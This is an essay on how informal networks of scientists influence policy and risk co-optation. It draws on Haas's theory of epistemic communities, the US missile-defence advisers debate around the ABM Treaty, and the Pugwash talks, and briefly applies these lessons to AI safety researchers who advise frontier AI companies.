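# Scientists' informal influence on decision-makers and its lessons for AI safety

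## What an epistemic community is and how its influence is judged

Governments and companies often have to make decisions about technologies that only specialists understand. Some of the advice they get comes from formal committees with a mandate and published minutes. Scientists also influence decisions informally, through colleagues, private meetings, conferences and changes of job, usually without the power to decide anything themselves. Historians and political scientists have given such networks part of the credit for Cold War limits on nuclear arms, the safety rules that followed the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and the protection of the ozone layer. Other advisers ended up defending the institutions they had hoped to restrain. Researchers who fear severe harm from artificial intelligence now advise the companies that build it, and many work for them. This gives practical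 importance to the old question of when an informal network of experts changes a decision and when the institution co-opts the experts instead.

### Haas's definition

*Introduction* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas, gives the standard account of these networks. It opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas called the networks epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge needed for policy in that domain. Its members share four things: values, which give them a reason to act; causal beliefs about what produces the problem and which policies would relieve it; tests of validity, so they agree on what would settle a dispute; and a policy aim, which is a set of problems to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better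 off for it. A network of whale biologists, for example, might share the value that whale stocks ought to last, the belief that catches above a certain level shrink them, an accepted method of counting whales, and the aim of limiting the catch.

The members of an epistemic community can come from several disciplines, including economics and engineering as well as the natural sciences, and they don't have to meet formally. The definition doesn't require them to be right, so a community can have a large influence and give bad advice. Haas was studying political influence, and he treated a community's consensus as accepted belief that later work might correct.

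To separate these communities from their neighbours, Haas compared what the members of each kind of group have in common.

| Group | Values | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Policy aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Lobby or protest movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Profession or discipline | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
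| Legislators and government agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community, because they share methods but disagree about what policy should achieve. The Keynesians among them could form an epistemic community. Specialists on whales took part in the disputes over whaling, along with industry managers protecting their income and environmental campaigners promoting a cause. A protest movement can also draw crowds or shift votes, but an epistemic community depends mainly on its reputation for expertise to get its members a hearing.

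An epistemic community should differ most clearly from a lobby in how it responds to contrary evidence. Haas expected the community's members to withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would continue. This standard is demanding, and a group can show that it meets it only if data contradict its beliefs. Most writers do not apply this standard. Dunlop's (2011) review of later research, *Epistemic Communities*, found that scholars rarely check for the four shared features and more often use the term for any group of experts who advise on policy.

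### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas's proposed causal sequence begins with uncertainty. Decision-makers face it when the success of their choice depends heavily on what other states do, or when an action has many consequences that nobody can fully estimate. Avoiding nuclear war was such a problem. The usual political rules of thumb, such as guessing at a rival's intentions, are of little use here. Decision-makers lack an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it, and they do not always notice this. Often they seek help only after a crisis or a failed policy, and sometimes a discovery by the experts themselves is the shock that prompts them.

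The special issue drew on two schools of thought about what leaders do next. Organisation theorists expect them to seek information and defer to whoever can give credible technical advice. Students of politics expect them to defer only to advice that serves their existing goals and widens their coalition. If the political account is right, the experts may only be lending support to a decision that leaders have already made. Haas allowed for both accounts, and noted that leaders in a real crisis may not know which course serves their political interests.

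The experts then interpret the problem. They can trace causes and effects, show how one issue affects another, draft policies, and help a government work out its own interests. This last kind of help probably has the most influence, because a government that comes to see its interests differently may change its policy without anyone forcing it to. Experts also narrow the options by declaring some unworkable, although politicians still make the choice.

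Haas acknowledged that leaders also consult experts for less creditable reasons. Some want to justify a policy they have already chosen. The experts then work out the details and help build support, and if the policy fails, the leaders can share the blame with them. Other leaders use the experts' statistics to defend waiting, hoping that somebody else will be responsible later. Even so, experts consulted for these reasons sometimes push a policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. Leaders' reasons for consulting experts are therefore weak evidence of what the experts achieved.

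In the last stage, the experts' view becomes part of institutions. Members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and officials build procedures around their ideas. The view can then outlast the crisis that led officials to adopt it, because organisations seldom reconsider past choices until another crisis forces them to. Such habits are powerful even when no experts are involved. Haas recounts that in the 1970s Norway's oil ministry applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier applied to oil tankers.

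The sequence can also stop early, or finish without producing an agreement. Haas treated G. John Ikenberry's study of British and American economic planning after the Second World War as a limiting case, in which experts could agree only on matters outside political dispute. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, experts reached a new consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the talks collapsed. That was arguably influence too, though it would not show up in a count of treaties.

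### Co-optation, compromise and capture

An expert who takes a post inside an agency gains a more lasting influence on its decisions but also becomes its employee, which exposes the expert to co-optation. In co-optation, an institution takes in its critics or advisers so that they support it and no longer constrain it. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, describe it as the use of apparently cooperative practices to absorb challengers without giving them any new advantages. The challengers no longer appear independent, so they lose their credibility and eventually their political relevance. This is a serious loss for scientists, because most of their bargaining power comes from their credibility.

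Compromise can look like co-optation from outside, because in both cases former critics meet with the institution and soften their criticism. The difference is what the institution gives in return. Suppose a group of scientists wants a ban and accepts a limit. If the limit makes the institution do something it would otherwise have avoided, the scientists have compromised. If the institution carries on as planned, with the scientists' names on the announcement, it has co-opted them. Outsiders often don't know enough about the institution's plans to tell the two apart.

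Regulatory capture is a related failing in bodies with legal authority. An industry captures its regulator when it turns that authority to its own ends, for instance by drafting the rules or offering officials the prospect of well-paid jobs. An informal network has no such authority, but an institution can gain a good reputation from it, and perhaps its members' silence.

Co-optation can happen so gradually that neither party notices. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows the community mediation movement in the United States, which arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to a justice system that seemed costly, slow and unresponsive. Its supporters wanted local control over how people resolve conflicts. Over the next 25 years the movement became steadily more institutional and was co-opted to varying degrees as its relationship with the courts developed. Someone who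 looked only at the early years of such a relationship could easily mistake it for a success.

An institution that hopes to gain legitimacy from outside critics has good reason to leave them independent, because praise from a dependent group is unconvincing. Holdo and Bengtsson call this arrangement mutually assured autonomy and argue that it occurs often between social movements and state bodies. An invitation to critics to advise an institution is therefore not necessarily an attempt to co-opt them. An adviser's visible independence may also suit the institution, and does not by itself show that the advice has any effect.

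### Testing for influence and for co-optation

Experts' claims to have changed a decision warrant some scepticism, because anyone who was present when it changed has good reason to think they caused it. The earlier studies that Haas reviewed, on scientists' part in American policy and regulation, found at best small and short-lived effects. Employing more scientists evidently did not guarantee that anyone followed their advice, since the federal government's scientific and technical staff grew from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983.

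The remedy that Haas recommended is laborious. A researcher has to identify the members of the community, establish what they believed, trace what they did, show their effect on decision-makers at particular moments, and then look for other explanations and for credible outcomes that their influence ruled out. For a single decision, this boils down to four questions:

1. Did the experts hold the view before the decision-maker did? Early publications, testimony and speeches are better evidence than memoirs.
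2. Did the view reach someone with the power to act on it, by a route that documents or witnesses confirm?
3. Did the decision itself change, or only the language around it?
4. Would interests, events or public pressure have changed it anyway?

Experts' counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, and nobody can observe it directly. Haas suggested comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before, during and after its period of activity. Both comparisons help, but the governments that invite experts in may be those already leaning towards action, in which case the experts' presence is partly a result of the policy they seem to have caused. Influence is also rarely all or nothing. Experts may bring forward by some years a decision that was coming anyway, or supply the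 details of a limit that politicians already wanted. Both are real influence, though much less than reversing a government's position.

Testing for co-optation instead requires asking what the experts gave up and who rewarded them. They may have dropped a demand, held back criticism or signed a secrecy agreement. The reward may be a salary, a grant or just access to decision-makers, which some advisers value more than money.

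Payment alone is weak evidence of co-optation. Haas expected the shared beliefs of a community's members to outweigh their career interests. One of his examples was C. Everett Koop, the US Surgeon General, who personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. Haas also accepted that scientists inside a bureaucracy are not immune to institutional pressure or political temptation, and he cited work in the sociology of science on how funders' leanings and the hope of promotion steer researchers towards some questions and away from others. This steering is much harder to detect than a bribe, because a researcher who never studies an awkward question has no position on it to change. The clearest sign of co-optation is a change of position without a change in the evidence, especially soon after a grant or an appointment.

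The same group can be both influential and co-opted. Its members may win a real concession, take jobs in the office that administers it, and find a few years later that they can no longer say in public that the concession is failing.

### AI researchers and the companies they advise

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Its members study alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and work on tests for dangerous abilities and rules for companies and governments to adopt. Some are at universities, at non-profit organisations such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or in government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Many others work inside frontier AI companies, also called AI labs, which build the most capable models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google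 DeepMind. Advisers and companies overlap. For example, former OpenAI staff, several of them known for work on safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. It is debatable whether the community agrees on enough to meet Haas's definition, because its members share a worry but differ over how likely the harm is and what would prevent it.

These researchers mostly hope to influence decisions about whether to train or release a model and which safeguards it needs. Companies publish some of their commitments in safety policies, which tie safeguards to a model's level of capability. Haas built his theory around states, which can bind everyone in their territory and accept limits by treaty along with their rivals. By contrast, a company that adopts a costly safeguard binds only itself, and its competitors may profit. Its executives can act within days and without a legislature, which gives a persuasive adviser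 a chance to influence them, but they can reverse a decision just as fast. They rarely have to explain their decisions to outsiders, so the records that would show why they acted often stay private, which makes it even harder to tell what they would have done without the advice.

In Haas's sequence, a ministry turns to specialists because it does not understand the problem. A frontier AI company, however, usually knows more about its own models than any outsider does, so outside researchers need its permission to study them and may hesitate to offend it. Staff researchers advise the company that employs them, and it may pay them partly in shares, whose value depends on the business their advice could slow.

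## 1957 to 1972: American arms-control advisers and the weapons industry

Many of the scientists who advised American governments on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s also worked for the laboratories and companies that developed them. Historians disagree about whether these advisers restrained the arms race or contributed to it. The advisers usually get some of the credit for persuading the United States to limit its missile defences. Limiting defences may seem an odd aim for people who feared nuclear war, since a defence might save millions of lives.

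The US Army and Air Force awarded the first contracts for feasibility studies of anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defence in 1955, as the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel recount in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, and President Eisenhower responded in part by bringing scientists into the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee's members and panels went on to judge a series of proposed ABM systems, including Nike-Zeus, which the Army wanted. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a light defence of cities, mainly against China. President Nixon replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard, which was to have twelve sites and to protect American missiles as well. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in the ABM Treaty.

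### Why a defence could make war more likely

By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union were building bombers and missiles that could devastate each other very quickly. Strategists worried that in a crisis, a blip on a radar screen might be enough to convince one government that the other was about to attack, and that it was safer to attack first. Their remedy was strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by enlarging its arsenal. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, the historian Benjamin Wilson summarised the practical advice as putting missiles in hardened silos and in submarines that the enemy can't find. A government whose missiles will survive an attack can wait to see whether the blip is real.

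Missile defence threatens this condition, as a hypothetical example shows. Countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, one to a missile, and each thinks the prospect of 300 warheads arriving would deter anybody. A builds 400 interceptors, each able to destroy one warhead, so a full attack by B would now deliver only 600. B then adds 400 warheads, which brings the number delivered back to 1,000. If an interceptor costs $20 million, including its share of the radars, and a missile with its warhead costs $10 million, A has spent $8 billion and B has spent $4 billion without changing how many warheads either can deliver.

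A may be worse off than if it had built nothing, because B's planners had to assume that every interceptor would work. If only half of them do, B's enlarged force delivers 1,200 warheads instead of 1,000.

Before B's build-up, if a surprise attack by A would destroy 70 per cent of B's missiles before launch, the number of warheads that reach A depends on who strikes first.

| | A has no interceptors | A has 400 interceptors |
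|---|---|---|
| B attacks first, at full strength | 1,000 | 600 |
| A attacks first, and B replies with the 300 warheads it has left | 300 | 0 |

Without interceptors, A can expect 300 warheads in reply, enough to deter it, but with them it can expect none. Interceptors that would stop only two-fifths of a full attack would stop all of a weakened reply, so a defence is worth most to the country that shoots first. B's leaders can work this out too, and in a crisis they would be under pressure to launch before they lost their missiles. The 400 extra warheads would hardly help them, because only 420 of the 1,400 would survive A's attack and only 20 would get through. To be confident of getting 300 through, B would need more than 2,300. Submarines would be a better purchase. If they allowed 80 per cent of the original 1,000 warheads to survive, 400 would get through.

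The effect of interceptors also depends on what they protect. Interceptors around cities weaken the other side's deterrent, while those around missile silos help a country's own deterrent survive, which is much less objectionable under stability theory. A scientist could therefore oppose one missile defence and support another without being inconsistent, which is important in judging the advisers.

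Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who announced Sentinel, accepted much of this reasoning. Time's *The ABM*, a report on the debate of early 1969, quoted him as certain that the Soviets would react to offset any American advantage. The spread of multiple-warhead missiles in the 1960s and 1970s is a real counterpart to B's build-up. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, an obituary of one of the main advisers, attributes it partly to fear that the other side would deploy defences.

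This argument assumes that an attacker can always offset a defence cheaply, which some experts of the time denied. It also assumes, as *Time* observed, two rivals of roughly equal strength, and China had only a rudimentary nuclear programme in the mid-1960s. Four hundred working interceptors would stop a force of twenty missiles, and pressure for a defence grew as the Chinese programme did. In November 2026, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) still made the stability case against an American missile defence.

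### Adler's account: experts proposed and governments selected

The political scientist Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), published in the same special issue as Haas's introduction, is the most influential account of how this reasoning became policy. In Adler's account, leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations about such a war and how to control it had to come from theories and abstract models. Because these were technical, a group of specialists developed them. The American government then selected the group's ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviets. The ideas spread to Moscow, and the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty.

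Adler contrasted this evolutionary account, in which governments select ideas, retain them and pass them on, with structural realism, which explains international change by the distribution of power among states. If he is right, the balance of power alone does not explain the treaty, because somebody first had to work out why two enemies might both be better off without defences.

The group was not very united. Adler described it as an aggregation of factions that shared common ground against various intellectual and policy rivals. Wilson's research on the years 1957 to 1960 found that even the word "stability" was in dispute, according to *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, CISAC's summary of a talk Wilson gave at Stanford. Strategic analysts meant a static condition in which each side keeps a secure force and neither dares attack. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who worked on control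 systems, wanted comprehensive arms-control arrangements that would keep correcting the arms race through feedback, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. His plan would have changed the arsenals that the analysts' version left in place. It is doubtful whether such a coalition agreed on enough to meet Haas's definition.

Adler's term "selected" also leaves open why the government chose these ideas. It may have found them convincing, or it may equally have liked a theory that let it keep its missiles.

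Public opinion and Congress also influenced the decision. According to Peace Magazine, public opposition to nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate. A few years earlier, Congress had voted money for missile defence that the Defense Department refused to spend, but by 1969, Time reported, opposition to the Vietnam War had made legislators sceptical of the military's judgement on large technical projects. These pressures explain why it became hard to win domestic support for a nationwide defence, but not why the two governments settled on mutual limits, since the rationale for those came from stability theory. The experts probably made more difference to the form of the agreement than to the American retreat from large-scale deployment.

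### Wilson's case against the advisers

Wilson attacks this picture in *Strange Stability* (Harvard University Press, November 2025). He told the Harvard Gazette that the usual story is wrong, or at least incomplete, about both the theory and the people.

Wilson argues that American strategists can't have deduced their policy from the theory of strategic stability, because they were already talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability. They later used the theory flexibly, and sometimes inconsistently, to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. In *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2021), Wilson traced the economist Thomas Schelling's version of stability to macroeconomics. A passage adapted from the book also notes that an English criminologist coined the noun "deterrence" in the 1850s to describe the effect of punishment on criminals. Borrowing a concept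 does not discredit it, but the inconsistency is a more serious problem, because a theory that can justify any weapon gives a government no reason to refuse one.

Wilson claims that the advisers represented the institutions they were supposed to restrain, including very successful weapons contractors. He calls them "R&D elites" because, he says, they always wanted more research and development. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* (2025), the advisers publicly criticised government policies on technical grounds, and their criticism tended to show that their own research needed more money. If an adviser says that an interceptor can't tell warheads from decoys, the obvious next step is to fund a better radar. Matias (2026), in an essay also called *Strange Stability* that reads the book in light of present-day warnings about AI, quotes Wilson's name for the advisers'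 position, the "doctrine of development without deployment". Laboratories and research contractors can do well under such a doctrine even if the government never buys the finished weapon.

Wilson thinks disarmament suffered most. Cold War arms controllers worked hard to argue that it was utopian. They said that nobody could verify it, and that nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so the first country to rearm would have a big advantage. Stability theory gives the point about rearming some support. Ten hidden warheads change nothing if two countries have 1,000 each, but they might decide a war if both countries otherwise have none. Wilson replies that the argument was very convenient for the research organisations the arms controllers represented. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't refute it. A better reply would be that the argument applies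 to complete disarmament and gives little reason not to cut 1,000 warheads to 300.

It is also uncertain how much the advisers contributed to disarmament's defeat. *Containing science*, a doctoral dissertation on scientists who challenged nuclear weapons, puts more of the responsibility on the state. When scientists gave moral reasons for ending the arms race, some had their loyalty questioned. When they gave technical reasons, the government promoted technical objections from scientists who favoured the weapons, and at times it tried to co-opt the critics' arguments. If so, the advisers' case against disarmament was one of several means the government used to oppose it, and disarmament might well have failed without their case.

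### Bethe and Garwin

The sharpest dispute concerns the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. Bethe, of Cornell University, won a Nobel Prize for explaining how the sun produces energy and helped design the first atomic bombs. Garwin worked for IBM and advised the government on weapons for decades. Their friends and colleagues saw them as public-spirited critics. In their tribute *In Memoriam*, Garwin and von Hippel (2005) called Bethe a citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race.

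In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* explaining how an attacker could defeat a missile defence. Interceptors that work above the atmosphere have to distinguish warheads from light decoys, which follow the same path in a vacuum, and a nuclear explosion at high altitude can blind the defender's radars. The article helped make missile defence a public issue.

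Wilson returned to the subject in January 2026 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, under a title saying that the pair had served the system they publicly criticised. He drew largely on Bethe's papers and the records of advisory panels. In a long reply, *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026), the historian Barton Bernstein examined much of this evidence and found it weaker than it looked.

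Part of the evidence concerns private advice. Wilson wrote that in 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee saw "valid arguments" in its recommendation on Nike-Zeus, but the committee had written only that there "may be" valid arguments. Wilson also read a letter Bethe wrote that October as recommending $335 million for missile defence, about $3.7 billion in 2025 dollars. Bernstein thinks the letter is ambiguous and may have endorsed a $63 million cut. For October 1965, Wilson cited an 18-page panel report that favoured designing and evaluating a defence and continuing research. Bernstein concedes that the quotations were accurate, but Wilson left out a warning near the beginning that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage". Bernstein suspects that the eleven panel members reached an uneasy compromise and gave the programme's supporters some research in place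 of the deployment they wanted. He more or less admits that this is a guess, and nobody has yet put together the panel's internal papers to test it. The guess is reasonable, but it only attributes a kinder motive to the policy Wilson complains about, development without deployment.

Bethe and Garwin agreed to changes before their 1968 article was published. Wilson acknowledged that it was hard to say why, but concluded that they seemed to have calculated that they could publicly oppose the Pentagon and remain insiders. Bernstein found no evidence of such a calculation. He pointed out that *Scientific American* advertised the article as showing how to "nullify" every system so far proposed, whereas Bethe and Garwin wrote of ways to "reduce" a system's effectiveness, which left room for a light defence. Bernstein suggests that this may have been what troubled the magazine's editor, Dennis Flanagan,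 in January 1968. On this reading, the magazine was partly responsible for readers' exaggerated idea of the physicists' opposition.

Neither man hid his qualified position for long. Early in 1969 Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that Sentinel's components were "well designed". By Time's account, he also accepted the use of Sprint, the short-range interceptor, to protect missile silos, but criticised the role of Spartan, the long-range one, a position consistent with stability theory. In July 1969 Garwin sent every senator a three-page letter against Safeguard, attacking its cost, its effectiveness and the need for it. In the same letter he wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." He can hardly be accused of concealing his work from the senators who were about to vote, although a reader of *Scientific American* a year earlier might have formed a different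 impression.

The evidence of financial ties is too weak to support the charge, at least against Garwin. Bernstein asked for firm evidence that Garwin had consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952, and thought he very likely had not. Bernstein did not deny Bethe's paid work for contractors, but objected that Wilson had assumed, without much analysis, that it shaped Bethe's views. The government has since closed Bethe's papers to researchers on national-security grounds, so other historians can't check the documents unless Wilson puts his copies online.

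The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published three more replies, by von Hippel, Herbert Lin and Garwin's son Tom. Von Hippel had worked with both of the accused physicists, so two of the four defenders were close to them. That does not make the defenders wrong, and it would be inconsistent to dismiss them for their ties while objecting when Wilson treats the advisers' connections the same way. Other historians have welcomed the book. Alex Wellerstein writes that it shows liberal defence scientists to have been "effectively co-opted", but this comes from an endorsement reprinted by the bookseller Allstora, and publishers print only favourable endorsements.

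Wilson's earlier view was milder. A grant abstract on Grantome for his doctoral dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders* (2014), describes experts who "mixed multiple roles and commitments" and did not divide into government functionaries and radical dissidents. That description seems to fit Bethe and Garwin better than the one in the 2026 article.

### What the financial ties show

The advisers' ties to the weapons industry don't show that their advice was wrong. A radar's ability to tell a warhead from a balloon does not depend on who employs the physicist assessing it, and anyone can redo the arithmetic of interceptors and warheads. Safeguard's fate is consistent with the critics' low opinion of it. The government built only one of the twelve planned sites, near Grand Forks in North Dakota, and declared it fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to deactivate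 it. By then, however, the treaty had restricted what Safeguard could do.

The weapons industry also had no single interest for its advisers to serve. Time estimated that more than 3,000 companies stood to profit from missile defence, and scientists who opposed deployment were arguing against the interests of all of them. But a company that made warheads or decoys might have benefited from the argument that the attacker always wins. To show that money influenced an adviser's opinion, a historian would have to match changes in that opinion to the dates of particular contracts.

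A better case can be made that the government selected the advice because it suited the defence establishment. The version of stability that prevailed required less change to the arsenals and their suppliers than the other ideas on offer around 1960. Adler treats selection as just the way an idea becomes policy, and Wilson supplies a motive for it. But the selection was not very strict. Wiesner, who had wanted much more than static deterrence, became President Kennedy's science adviser. Bethe argued for many years for a nuclear test ban, which would have obstructed the design of new warheads. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such people *always* pressed for more weapons research.

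The outcome is mixed evidence of co-optation. The government gave up a large deployment that it had announced and that thousands of companies wanted, but it kept its research programmes and multiplied its warheads.

Advisers' ties to the weapons industry show that many were less independent than the public believed. Secrecy made this more serious. Even an honest adviser could not correct an official who misused confidential advice without breaking ranks. Primack and von Hippel describe officials publicly misrepresenting what their advisers had told them about the effectiveness of Sentinel and then of Safeguard. In his letter to the senators, Garwin urged scientists and engineers to speak out and to admit that Safeguard would do little to help American missiles survive. Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973.

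## 1957 to 1987: Western scientists' unofficial talks with Soviet colleagues

The argument against missile defence could produce a treaty only if the Soviet Union accepted it too. That was far from certain in the early 1960s, when Soviet commanders still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. In Adler's account, the argument spread from American specialists to Moscow. One of the main routes was the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks like these, between people from rival states who can carry ideas to their governments, are called back channels or Track II talks. Pugwash and Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran it for many years, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. There is good evidence that the talks changed the minds of some Soviet scientists,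 but much weaker evidence that those scientists then changed Soviet policy, at least until the 1980s.

### How Pugwash began

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was far more powerful than expected. The fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, and one of them died. In July 1955, amid growing alarm about the new weapons, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). They came as individuals and, at least in principle, represented nobody else. They aimed to influence governments, keep scientists in touch with each other and educate the public.

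Their host was Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, who paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. An Austrian foundation covered most of the cost of the third and fourth, and in the 1960s the host country's science academy usually paid. Attendance was by invitation only but had reached 175 by 1962.

Eaton was generous but indiscreet. He made no secret of his friendship with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and in 1960 he received the Lenin Peace Prize. Sachse's *Patronage Impossible* reports that a news agency quoted him that September as saying that "his" scientists would meet next in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from communist China. A presidential election was under way, and several Americans had already withdrawn from the Moscow conference because they feared attacks at home. The American participants publicly distanced themselves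 from Eaton. Zaidi's *The Pugwash scientists’ conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* defends him as genuinely committed to peace, but the problem was his indiscretion. Wiesner, President Kennedy's future science adviser, also thought that the chemist Linus Pauling should stay away. Pauling had refused to give a Senate subcommittee the names of his fellow campaigners, and his presence would have brought bad publicity.

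The Moscow conference went ahead in late November 1960, under a rule that nobody could issue publicity without consulting the organisers. Wiesner and Walt Rostow, both future Kennedy advisers, attended, and Sachse credits them with the first contact between the coming administration and the Soviet government. She thinks such contacts helped keep the test-ban negotiations going until 1963, when the nuclear powers agreed to ban all tests except those underground. The scientists had gained a hearing in Washington partly by keeping their distance from their patron and from a leading campaigner, a modest sacrifice they made before any government had conceded anything.

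### Persuading the Soviet delegates

American scientists had worked out the case against missile defence at home before they brought it to the talks. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) reports that in 1964 they presented it to Soviet colleagues and proposed a treaty to limit such defences. The proposal must have sounded odd to people who had lived through the German invasion, since it meant leaving most of their cities open to nuclear attack. It also conflicted with the Soviet plan to strike first, for which interceptors would have been useful.

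Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, has done the most to trace what happened next. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of deterrence and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The best-documented convert is Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist who headed the Soviet Pugwash group and was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Sources differ about exactly what he thought, but he seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964. He was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who met him before and after these meetings believed that they had changed his view. Von Hippel names a second senior convert, Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet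 fusion programme.

The large annual conferences were probably not enough by themselves, since much of the persuading took place on private visits and in smaller gatherings that grew out of the conferences, such as the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who later directed the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. But the smaller meetings depended on acquaintances that the conferences had made possible. Before 1957 American and Soviet scientists hardly knew each other and had almost no opportunity to talk about nuclear policy. They had become friendlier by the nineteenth conference, in the Black Sea resort of Sochi, where Time reported that Millionshchikov was playing Frisbee with an American specialist on Russian affairs.

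The talks probably persuaded some Soviet scientists to oppose missile defence when journals alone would not have, or would have taken longer. They could read the American debate in journals, but American articles mostly discussed American interests. At a private meeting, a Soviet physicist could ask what the argument meant for his own country, raise objections and come back to them a few months later. He could also judge whether the person making the argument believed it. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash did come to oppose missile defence through reading and their own reflection, but they seem to have been unusually independent-minded.

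### The treaty and the case for influence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory. Each could protect two places, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, but in 1974 they reduced this to one. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards so that they could not guide interceptors over the interior. The treaty lasted for about a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved, until the United States withdrew in June 2002 (Farabaugh and Holmes, 2019, *Did abandoning the ABM Treaty make America safer?*). Pugwash (2002) attributed the treaty's end partly to a small but well-placed group of missile-defence supporters in the US Congress.

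Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case that scientists helped lead the Soviet government to accept these limits. He used the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. In a favourable review, Abrams (2001) noted that he also compared the scientists' role with alternative explanations.

One reason to think the talks had influence is that Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash had personal or institutional ties to the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, and the small commission that handled arms control. The leadership also followed the talks. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them, and senior leaders noticed the disagreement. Government officials attended a meeting of the bilateral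 study group that December. In the same period, Soviet officials began to use the stability argument themselves, in public and in private conversations with Americans.

Evangelista's case lacks a document or a witness to show that a scientist put the argument to Brezhnev and that Brezhnev accepted it. Notes of a 1994 conversation, published by Russian Peace and Democracy as *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, record that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Rubinson (2019) points out in *Pugwash literature review* that the conferences' privacy makes the shortage of evidence worse. Soviet policy-making was so secretive that the gap does not count for much against Evangelista, but it leaves the most important link in his case to inference.

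*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) quotes a draft report from September 1972 in which Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with leading to six international agreements, including the ABM Treaty and the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Millionshchikov was writing to justify continued government support for Pugwash, so his claim is poor evidence of influence, but it suggests that he expected his superiors to find it plausible.

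A later case study, written for philanthropists, divides the argument for back channels into six claims and grades the evidence that Pugwash and the ABM Treaty provide for each.

| Claim | Evidence from Pugwash and the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|
| The talks produced new policy ideas | None |
| The talks changed what participants wanted | Strong |
| The participants would not have changed otherwise | Weak |
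| The participants changed their governments' policy | Weak |
| The talks let the two sides share information and build relationships | None for sharing information, strong for relationships among scientists |
| The participants advanced solutions that both sides could accept | Weak |

"Weak" means that the evidence favours the claim without settling it. The case study relies heavily on *Unarmed Forces*, so the grades are a reading of Evangelista's evidence, not independent confirmation of it. They are still useful because they separate whether the talks changed a Soviet physicist's mind from whether he affected what Brezhnev signed, and the first could happen without the second.

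### Other reasons the Soviet Union had to sign

Evangelista himself lists other factors that favoured cooperation. By about 1970 the two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither government had to accept a limit while it was behind. The arms race also strained the Soviet economy more than the larger American one. Khrushchev had complained in 1960 that missiles were not cucumbers, since nobody could eat them, and that a country needed only so many. Cost can explain why a government would build fewer interceptors. It explains less well why Soviet leaders would give up the right to build more, unless they also believed, as the scientists argued, that American interceptors would force them to buy more missiles.

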